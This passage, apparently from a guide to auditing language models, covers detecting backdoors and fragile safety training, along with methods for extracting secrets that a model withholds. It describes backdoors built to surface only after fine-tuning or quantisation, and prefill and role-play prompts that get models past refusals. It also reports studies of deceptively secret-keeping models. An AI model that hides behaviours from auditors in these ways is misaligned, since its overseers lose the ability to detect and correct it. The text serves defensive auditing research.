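All the models come from one base model, and the researchers trained each only once. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. The researchers didn't test much smaller shares, at which the strongest directions in the weight difference might describe only the legitimate training. Zhong and Raghunathan's results are some evidence that the directions are useful in other models, but where they report the training data, their backdoored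 models also had plenty of triggered examples.

### Which comparison to run first

An auditor who can see only output probabilities should start with Diff Mining, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, and run it on texts in several languages and on several subjects. Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary, because an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens would hide small increases in probability among unlikely ones. The auditor can then write prompts about the subjects it finds and compare the two models' answers. If it finds nothing, the model could still have a backdoor trained to leave no trace in ordinary outputs.

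An auditor with both sets of weights should start with the weight difference, using a J++-lens if one exists for the base model. It helps to check first how much each matrix has changed, because an unchanged matrix leaves this method nothing to decode, and Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an unusually large difference can expose weights that someone has rearranged. Diff Mining should come next, even if the weights have already produced a lead. The activation difference lens can come third, since it seldom beat the other two in the test by Petrowitsch and colleagues. That test may understate its value, because it left out the steering and the AI agent that normally accompany the lens.

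Without a trusted base model, none of these comparisons can work as designed. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the suspect model's own weights instead of the difference between its weights and the base model's. Allowing false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations, their monitor caught every triggered conversation in two of five models, but only 7%, 43% and 45% in the others. It is better to look for a related model to compare with. Minder and colleagues found that they could use the original pretrained model in place of the exact starting point when comparing activations. If there is no related model, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is an option because it needs only the suspect model.

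Comparing both weights and outputs is worthwhile when the auditor has access to both, because the changes that defeated one kind of comparison barely affected the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a backdoor hidden from both at once, so an auditor who finds nothing with either still can't rule out a backdoor.

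## Retrain copies to test whether safety behaviour has become fragile

Comparing weights, activations or outputs can help an auditor find a behaviour that some prompt already triggers. A fragile model may have no such prompt, so the direct test is to train a copy of it on harmless data and then check whether the copy is still safe. Bakman and colleagues prove that querying the unmodified model can't replace this test, however many queries the auditor sends.

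### Safe now and safe after an update

Their definitions start with a set $\mathcal O$ of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input and an output that the model must not give in response, such as a request for help with a bomb and an answer containing instructions. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is statically aligned if

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal O.$$

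Ordinary safety tests check this property on a sample of inputs. The other definition concerns what happens after an update, meaning one step of gradient descent on a dataset $\mathcal V$:

$$\theta^+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta;\mathcal V)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the dataset and $\alpha$ is the step size. The model is robustly aligned for $\mathcal V$ if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step for every $\alpha \ge 0$. Bakman and colleagues regard this as a minimum requirement because ordinary fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

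They prove that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no black-box method can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. Subject to some technical conditions, this holds for any forbidden pairs and any dataset, including harmless data unrelated to the forbidden behaviour.

### The same outputs from different weights

The proof relies on pairs of networks like the earlier two, which both output six times their input. A simpler pair has the form $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. The balanced network has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and the lopsided one has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return their input unchanged.

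We now train both on one example, with input $x = 1$ and target output 1.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the current error, $1 - 1.1 = -0.1$, times the other weight. The step size is 0.01.

| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_1$, $w_2$ before | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Gradients | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.01, −1 |
| Weights after one step | 1.001, 1.001 | 10.0001, 0.11 |
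| Output at $x = 1$ after one step | 1.002 | 1.100 |

The lopsided network has learned the example almost perfectly, while the balanced one has hardly moved. If any output above 1.05 were harmful, the same step would make one network unsafe and leave the other safe. For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after the step is

$$1 + 0.001\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + 0.000001.$$

Queries reveal only the product of the weights, but the effect of training depends on the sum of their squares, which can be any number from 2 upwards.

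Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the end of a network as $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2 A$ and $W_1$ by $A^{-1}W_1$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The two factors cancel, so the function stays the same. But after one training step, the output at some other input $x_0$ is

$$f^+(x_0) = f(x_0) - \alpha\,(\bar x^\top x_0)\, W_2 S W_2^\top - \alpha\, \bar x^\top W_1^\top S^{-1} W_1 x_0 + \alpha^2 f(\bar x)\,(\bar x^\top x_0),$$

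where $S = AA^\top$ and $\bar x$ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it. The first and last terms depend only on the function, which an auditor can query. The two middle terms contain $S$, which doesn't affect any output before the step.

In the one-dimensional case, rewriting the weights changes only how far the output moves towards the target. With at least two hidden units and two input coordinates, $A$ can be chosen to make $f^+(x_0)$ equal any value, barring a few coincidences. One harmless step can therefore produce a forbidden output on an input that wasn't in the training data. Bakman and colleagues state in a short summary of the work that a network with $h$ hidden units can hide up to $h-1$ forbidden pairs this way and produce all the forbidden outputs after the same step.

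The theorem is about what can exist, so it gives no reason to think a particular model is fragile. Its proof approximates the given model with a simple network and then trains only the last two matrices. The requirement that the model stay safe for every step size is also very strict. Even the balanced network would reach 1.1 with a step size of about 0.49. A practical test has to check whether the suspect model changes much more than a normal model under the same training.

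The theorem limits only what queries can reveal. Anyone who can read the weights of the two small networks will see that one has 10 and 0.1 where the other has 1 and 1.

### One training step on ordinary data

Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to test whether language models can behave this way. They made separate versions for three failures: answering harmful requests, giving dishonest answers, and revealing data that the model was supposed to have forgotten. They then took one training step with a step size of $10^{-4}$ on ordinary data. This data came from Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of general instructions, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems.

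The next table gives the results for Llama. The safety score is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, that another model judged safe. The honesty score is the share of correct answers to trivia questions. The last column shows how well the model answers questions about fictitious authors whose details it was meant to forget, so a lower score is better.

| Data for the single step | Safety, normal model | Safety, fragile model | Honesty, fragile model | Forgotten data, fragile model |
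|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| 32 Alpaca examples used in making the fragile models | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 1.000 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| GSM8K | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.000 |

The normal model never revealed any forgotten data, and its honesty score stayed between 0.575 and 0.588. The Alpaca step didn't simply break the fragile models, since the version that recovered the forgotten data scored 0.933 on a test of general knowledge before the step and 0.927 afterwards.

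An auditor who tried only GSM8K would have missed all three failures, and one who tried only Dolly would have missed the dishonesty. For Mistral, a step on Dolly did make the fragile model dishonest, with a score of 0.185, but recovered only 17.5% of the forgotten data.

Bakman and colleagues couldn't produce the effect with a step size of $10^{-5}$. The resulting Llama was already unsafe before the step, with an AdvBench score of 0.54, and the step hardly changed it. The version made for a step of $10^{-4}$ was less sensitive to the auditor's choice of step size, since it failed at all ten sizes they tried between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$.

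Longer retraining can make fragility harder to detect. After two steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama's AdvBench score was 0.023, but after 200 steps it had risen to 0.185. On other Alpaca examples, it reached 0.342 after 100 steps. These scores are still far below the normal model's, but a less fragile model might recover enough to be missed, so it's worth testing copies from early in the retraining as well as the final one.

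Before the step, the fragile models' outputs were similar to the normal models', but not provably identical as in the theorem. On 1,960 harmful questions from HarmfulQA, the fragile Llama gave unsafe answers 5.3% of the time and the normal one 3.4%. The difference is about three standard errors, so output comparison could tell the models apart, but it wouldn't show which was fragile. When a second judge rated the same kind of answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the fragile model was rated safer, with a score of 1.66 against the normal model's 1.98.

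Bakman and colleagues accept that broader testing might reveal such models, but argue that a model could be fitted to any fixed benchmark. To test how much a model could hide, they used random strings that it would produce only after a training step. The number of strings it could hide grew roughly in proportion to the size of the adapter they trained. They describe this as growth with model scale, but they varied only the adapter size on a single 3B model. It is still unknown whether ordinary training ever produces such extreme fragility.

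### Behaviours that appear only after users fine-tune

A user who adapts a downloaded model will normally train it for far more than one step. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied models altered so that a hidden behaviour would appear during such fine-tuning. They trained each altered model and a normal version for 2,000 steps on harmless data. The table shows how often two versions of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests.

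| Fine-tuning data | Normal model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the altered model looked slightly safer than the normal one. Afterwards, it was much less safe on every dataset. The normal model also became far less safe, so an auditor who had tested only that model on code might have concluded that someone had tampered with it.

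In another experiment, the hidden behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers to unrelated questions. An altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did this in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning, 65.3% after fine-tuning on maths, and only 0.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In Bakman and colleagues' models, by contrast, Alpaca exposed the problem and a step on maths did not. Gloaguen and colleagues think general instruction data directly counteracts the advertising because it teaches the model to give normal answers.

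The training settings also affected the result. For an altered Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on medical questions, the rate of advertising was as follows.

| Change from the standard settings | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 43.6% |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% |
| Adapter instead of all weights | 8.8% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% |
| Learning rate one-fifth as high | 4.8% |
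| Plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as robust to users' choices. That may be fair for an attacker, who needs only some users to activate the behaviour. But the same figures suggest that an auditor who does a single run with the wrong settings could easily miss it. A rate of 4.8% would still give about 72 mentions in the paper's sample of 1,500 answers, but the auditor would have to notice that unrelated answers kept mentioning the same company.

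Retraining may also activate a behaviour that still needs a trigger. In another version, fine-tuning on medical questions made the model advertise in 49.2% of answers when the prompt contained the word "sudo", but in 0.4% when it didn't. Ordinary prompts would miss this even in a retrained copy. An auditor who suspects this can repeat the trigger searches on the copy, where the behaviour is no longer dormant.

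Gloaguen and colleagues suggest two ways to expose these changes with much less computation than fine-tuning. Reducing the altered Llama-3.2-1B to 4-bit precision raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, although 8-bit precision had no effect. Adding enough random noise to its weights raised the rate to 99.1%. This evidence comes from one small model and one behaviour. Because compression alone can trigger a hidden behaviour, the auditor should also test any compressed version that people are likely to use.

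### Safety lost by accident

Most fragility probably arises without an attacker. The normal Llama-3.2-3B complied with 42.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless code, up from 4.4% before. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie, Song and Luo in which overfitting a model to ten harmless examples undid its safety training. They also cite work by Guan and colleagues showing that unusual examples within harmless datasets can be especially damaging.

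Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the normal Llama-3.2-1B complied with 13.9% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 32.6% after fine-tuning on code and 8.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions. The normal loss of safety depends on the model and the data, so an auditor can't use a fixed figure for it.

Researchers have tried to make safety training more durable, mainly to stop people from removing it with harmful data. Their claims have often failed when others repeated the tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues overturned results for two prominent defences, RepNoise and TAR, by changing details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning data.

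Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness at 21 points over three passes through the data, using StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. They ran the same attack on undefended models for comparison.

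All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and the mean increase in harmfulness was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B, and in some other runs the attack made the model harmful only by also making it less capable.

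*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including five with defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and method, and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while reducing the score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one result above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

Neither study gives a rate of accidental failure, because Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful data, and Hossain and colleagues selected the worst result from attacks that included both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. Their results still limit what an auditor can infer from a determined attack. If every model becomes harmful under one, the suspect model's failure is not evidence that anyone made it fragile. The more useful test is whether the suspect becomes unsafe after fine-tuning on harmless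 data that leaves a comparable model safe.

### Run the test beside a control

An auditor with the weights can turn these findings into a procedure:

1. Measure the behaviours of concern in the suspect model, the base model and at least one control fine-tune. Include a test of general ability.
2. Choose several harmless datasets, such as general instructions, code and maths, along with the data that users of the model are most likely to train on.
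3. Fine-tune copies of all the models with identical data, settings and random seeds. Try several learning rates, and train all the weights in some runs and an adapter in others.
4. Save copies after one step, after about ten and a hundred, and at the end of a full fine-tune of perhaps 2,000 steps.
5. Repeat the measurements on every saved copy, and compare the suspect's change with the controls' change.
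6. Repeat any suspicious run with new seeds and new prompts.

The control must already have safety behaviour that retraining could weaken. If the fine-tuning under examination taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the base model may never have refused them. In that case the auditor needs a control fine-tune that also received safety training, preferably with a similar refusal rate before retraining.

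The test of general ability helps auditors avoid mistaking the damage from too large a training step for fragile safety behaviour. Even the normal Mistral model that Bakman and colleagues used broke down after one step at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. After such a step on Dolly, a judge's harmfulness rating for its AdvBench answers rose from 1.62 to 4.24 out of 5. Without a control, an auditor might have called that model fragile.

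A small drop in general ability before retraining is much less informative. Gloaguen and colleagues' altered Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.7% on a coding test, compared with 56.7% for the normal version. But harmless fine-tuning on code lowered the normal version's score further, to 34.8%.

With four datasets, three learning rates and two training methods, the auditor has 24 runs per model, or 72 for the suspect, the base and one control. Saving four copies from each run gives 288 copies to test. Running all of this is expensive for a large model, but the auditor can begin with a few short runs at ordinary settings, since Gloaguen and colleagues saw the hidden behaviour emerge within a few hundred steps.

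Running this many comparisons will also produce some false alarms. After the GSM8K step, the fragile Llama's safety score on AdvBench fell from 0.954 to 0.923, while the normal model's score didn't change. That fall is about two standard errors for 500 prompts. It correctly indicated fragility in this case, but among dozens of comparisons an auditor should expect some differences of that size by chance, though not a fall to 0.085.

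A clean result covers only the kinds of training that the auditor tried. If the 24 setups were a random sample of those that users choose, and none exposed a problem, up to about 12% of users' setups could still release a hidden behaviour, by the same reasoning as for clean prompts. A deliberately varied set is more likely to include the dangerous kinds, but the auditor can't use it to estimate such a percentage. Retraining can therefore reveal fragility in principle, but the auditor still has to search for the right update, much as they would search for a trigger.

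### Is a fine-tuning interface enough?

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through an interface, which gives an auditor more than black-box access. Bakman and colleagues prove that queries made before an update can't certify how the model will behave after it. But an auditor with a fine-tuning interface can make the update and query the result, which would be enough to distinguish the balanced network from the lopsided one.

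Such an interface may still be a weak substitute for access to the weights. Hossain and colleagues describe defences that a company can apply while customers fine-tune the model, such as adding safety examples to the data, and others that repair the model afterwards. These would protect customers but could also hide how fragile the underlying model is. The company may also restrict the learning rate, allow only adapters or return only the final version. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, using an adapter reduced the advertising from 43.6% to 8.8% of answers.

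The auditor also needs a control on the same interface, because the company's settings may affect a normal model too. If the company offers the base model or a comparable fine-tune there, the auditor can train it and the audited model on the same data. The results then show what customers are likely to get from that service, but not what would happen if the company changed its fine-tuning process or released the weights.

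### Predict fragility without retraining

An auditor with the weights might be able to avoid some of the retraining by examining gradients. Let $s(\theta)$ be the score that a model gives a particular harmful answer. For a small step on the data $\mathcal V$, calculus predicts that the score will change by about

$$\Delta s \approx -\alpha\, \nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta;\mathcal V).$$

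The score rises if training on the data moves the weights in a direction that favours the harmful answer. In the toy example, with the output at $x = 1$ as the score, the formula predicts a rise of 0.002 for the balanced network and 0.100 for the lopsided one. Both predictions are almost exactly right, and neither requires a training step. For a language model, the auditor could calculate the predicted rise for many harmful answers and harmless datasets, and compare the suspect model with its controls.

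The formula becomes less reliable as training continues, because the gradients change with the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this is a central problem, because even if training starts in a direction that doesn't affect safety, the curvature of the loss can bend its path towards one that does. The paper proposes estimating a "coupling parameter" before training to assess this risk, then monitoring how far the updates move in safety-related directions. It also calls the loss of alignment an intrinsic property of gradient-based fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the normal Llama-3.2-1B that became safer after training on medical questions.

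*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures curvature separately for each block $b$ of a model's weights. Given $N$ harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, it computes

$$\widehat F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_b^{(i)}\, g_b^{(i)\top},$$

where $g_b^{(i)}$ is the gradient for example $i$. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures the block's sharpness, or how strongly the refusals react to the most damaging small change. The paper compares sharpness before and after harmless fine-tuning. An auditor could instead compare the suspect with the base model, which requires no further training.

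In the toy example, where the only target is 1.1, the largest eigenvalue is 0.02 for the balanced network and 1.00 for the lopsided one, so the measure would distinguish them. But if the target were 1, which both networks already output, every gradient and both eigenvalues would be zero. The same could happen in a language model that refuses with near certainty, because its gradients on refusals would be tiny however fragile the model was. Unusual sharpness is therefore a good reason to retrain a copy, but the test is still worth running when sharpness is normal.

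## Test for knowledge the model holds but does not state

Retraining can bring back knowledge as well as unsafe behaviour, as it did in some of Bakman and colleagues' fragile models. An auditor therefore can't rely only on a model's outputs to judge what it has learned.

For an audit, we can say a model holds a fact if the fact affects some of its outputs, or if someone can recover the fact from that model more easily than from a model that never learned it. Each test then needs a second model for comparison.

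| Case | Evidence that the model holds it | Comparison that guards against a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the model learned in fine-tuning and withholds | It uses the fact in tasks that depend on it, or completes a sentence with it | The base model does neither |
| A belief that training on invented documents changed | It applies the belief to related problems and keeps it under challenge | The base model gives the original answer |
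| Knowledge that "unlearning" suppressed | Retraining on other facts brings it back | The same retraining doesn't teach it to a model that never knew it |
| An ability locked behind a password | The ability appears with the password, or after training on a few examples | The base model needs many more examples |

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact but deny knowing it:

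- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word, which doesn't appear in its training data. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had introduced this design.
- The Secret Side Constraint model receives an ordinary request together with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.
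- The User Gender model answers questions about subjects such as health as if it knew the user's gender. There is a version for women and another for men.

The side-constraint model is a fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B, and the others are fine-tunes of Gemma 2 9B. Before trying to extract the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used them. For example, they asked the Taboo model to choose any word and give hints about it. A model that holds the secret should keep choosing the same word. The base models scored at or near chance on these checks, and the fine-tuned models did about as well as a base model with the secret written in its prompt.

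An auditor can use this kind of check because a fact that a model uses must change some of its answers. Output comparison can therefore in principle find the fact even if the model denies knowing it. In the User Gender case, the auditor would ask both models many questions that don't mention gender but whose best answers depend on the user's gender. But the auditor has to think of testing for gender first, because each answer looks reasonable on its own.

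### Where black-box methods won

To compare extraction techniques, the researchers used a smaller language model as the auditor. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one technique, then guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the hidden instruction. Some prompts were ordinary requests, and the secret-keeping models' answers contained clues. Others demanded the secret directly, and those models usually refused.

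The best techniques for these direct demands needed no access to the model's internals. One was to prefill the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". The other was to begin a user message with words such as "Yes, it's:" and let the model finish it, in case the model had been trained to keep the secret only when writing the assistant's messages. With either technique, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and on the user's gender. Adding noise to the activations, sampling more randomly, and using a long prompt full of examples of an assistant revealing secrets all had little effect.

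The internal methods did better than the refusals alone, but much worse than prefilling. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports the best of these internal results as 52% for the hidden instruction and 4% for Taboo. The black-box methods also largely failed on Taboo.

The wording of a prefilled answer mattered a great deal for the User Gender models. In a preliminary test, ten different openings succeeded between 44.6% and 88.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Every opening worked at least 98% of the time for the hidden instruction, and none produced the Taboo word.

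Cywiński and colleagues think Taboo training suppressed the English token for the secret word but left the concept intact. When the opening of its answer was prefilled, the model often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Asking for the word in another language didn't help by itself, but doing so with a prefilled opening greatly raised the success rate. An auditor should therefore try several languages and several openings.

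These success rates measure how well an auditor model can identify a secret when the kind of secret (a word, an instruction or a gender) is known in advance. The best opening for the User Gender model even included "The gender I've concluded for you is:". Someone auditing a downloaded model would first have to suspect that it held information about the user's gender. The base model will also complete such a sentence, so the auditor should give both models the same opening many times and look for a consistent difference.

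### Looking for the secret in activations

The internal methods were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, and a variant of the logit lens that lists the tokens whose input vectors are closest to an activation. A sparse autoencoder produces far too many active features to read, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\ln\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general text. A feature for punctuation might have an average activation of 3 and be active on half of all tokens, for a score of 2.1. A feature for gold might have an average of only 1 but be active on one token in 10,000, and would score 9.2.

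On the ordinary requests, these methods clearly helped the auditor. When the Taboo model gave hints about gold, the logit lens listed "gold", "golden" and translations of the word. The same methods gave no benefit on the base model, except for a weak signal in the side-constraint setting, so most of the information came from the fine-tuning.

Methods that read activations worked less well on direct demands for the secret, because a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. An auditor should therefore record activations while the model does something that requires the fact. Reading tokens instead of written descriptions of features also helps, because the descriptions were less effective for these secrets.

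These results come from a revised version of the experiment. In an earlier draft, the Taboo and User Gender models were trained on little except their secrets, and the internal methods were unrealistically effective on Taboo. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, which made the methods less effective. Minder and colleagues saw a similar weakening when they mixed ordinary text into the data for their models.

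### Asking another model to read the activations

Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve on the internal methods with activation oracles, one of the tools in AuditBench. To give the oracle an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle's prompt then asks a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle learns from about a million examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a given activation. The training activations all come from the base model, so the auditor can train one oracle and use it on any fine-tune of that base. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours on newer H200s for a 70-billion-parameter model.

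The oracle succeeded 59% of the time on the hidden instruction, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. On Taboo, it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4%. The Taboo comparison may not be exact, because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 Taboo models, while Cywiński and colleagues averaged their results over three. Prefilling did far better than the oracle on the hidden instruction.

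Oracles can also read differences between the suspect model and the base model. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models trained on bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. An AI agent given the oracle's answers usually identified the subject of the advice, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. The activation difference lens did about as well.

An oracle's answer is a lead that the auditor has to check, because oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express doubt. An oracle's silence is no better as evidence, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. The paper also describes training two kinds of Taboo model, one that gives hints without naming the word and a stricter one that refuses more often, and notes that neither kind's silence implies that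 the concept is absent from the activations.

### Knowledge that censorship hides

Secrets that researchers implant may be easier or harder to extract than those that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies public models from Chinese developers. Qwen3 models often refuse or give false answers when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

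The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compiled more than 1,500 true facts that a good answer might include. Three techniques most reliably made the models more truthful:

- letting the model continue plain text without the chat format
- showing it examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions
- fine-tuning it on examples of honesty about other subjects

The plain-text technique worked well when the text described a censored AI and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose answer the model had to write. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

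When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to classify its own responses as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements had similar accuracy and needed less computation. This is convincing evidence that the censored models held many of the facts they denied.

An auditor who doesn't know the truth about a subject can still notice when a model's answers conflict. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions on which the models sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth, so sampling ten answers to each was informative. Sampling would not reveal conflicts in a model that always refused or always told the same lie. Conflicting answers can also mean that a model doesn't know, so the auditor should ask it to judge each answer and compare the results with those for uncontroversial questions.

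### Beliefs changed by synthetic documents

A fine-tune can also replace a true belief with a false one, which the model then states openly. The auditor has to think of the right question and find out whether the model still holds the original belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document fine-tuning, with a pipeline adapted from Wang and colleagues (2025). A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treat a false claim as true, and the model under study trains on them. Slocum and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages for each claim.

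They compared this method with two others. One puts a persuasive false claim in the model's instructions, and the other directly edits the weights associated with a fact. They measured how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways:

1. They gave it tasks for which the claim mattered indirectly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs should reflect the extra heat.
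2. They put the belief under pressure. They told the model that it had trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
3. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

Instructions affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model abandoned the belief under pressure, so it evidently still had the original knowledge. Weight editing did poorly throughout. Synthetic documents often produced beliefs that passed all three kinds of test, and the model sometimes defended them with details from the invented documents. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

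How well the false beliefs survived depended on how plausible they were.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under pressure, and the strictest probe missed it every time |
| Event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held, and the strictest probe missed three of five |
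| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held, but the strictest probe detected it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and the strictest probe detected it |

The strictest probing test was a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. If a probe still classified a false claim as false, something in the activations distinguished that claim from true ones.

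The probes may be detecting something other than disbelief. One relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how "normal" a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The implanted true claims were included to control for such artefacts, but they can't remove all of them.

The tests can also give conflicting results. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. An auditor who finds conflicting results should report both, since the problem-solving test predicts how the model will solve physics problems and the critique shows that it can still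 use the correct knowledge.

The base model is again an important control, because only a change from its answers would point to fine-tuning. For events after its training data ended, Llama often agreed with the false version without any fine-tuning, because the real events were surprising.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

The simplest test of whether unlearning worked is to ask the same question in a different way. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could increase accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%. On a test with four options, guessing would give about 25%, so a model that scores below 10% is either avoiding the right answer or failing to answer in the required form. Neither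 behaviour shows that the model has lost the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal with information theory. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the correct answer to some question. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the year had been 1949, and the original model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference.

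Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use retraining as a practical test. They take facts that the developer tried to remove and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrain the model on four-fifths of these facts and test it on the rest. If it answers the remaining questions correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining, so it must have held them already.

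The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, including RMU, a leading technique that scrambles the model's activations on harmful prompts. They chose settings that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on other material. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

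The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 53%, which is about four-fifths of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to the original score. That is still far too much recovery for a method meant to delete information.

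The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove those birth years. Retraining recovered most of the facts after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored 90%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 28%, so those methods may have removed nearly all of the facts. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one such dataset.

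They also used the birth years for a control. They retrained a model that had never seen any of them, and its best score across several runs was 31.2% on the remaining people. That is close to guessing, especially for a best score, so the retraining itself had taught the model little or nothing about the test questions. An auditor needs the same control, using a base model that lacks the information. If the base model already has it, the auditor needs a different model that doesn't.

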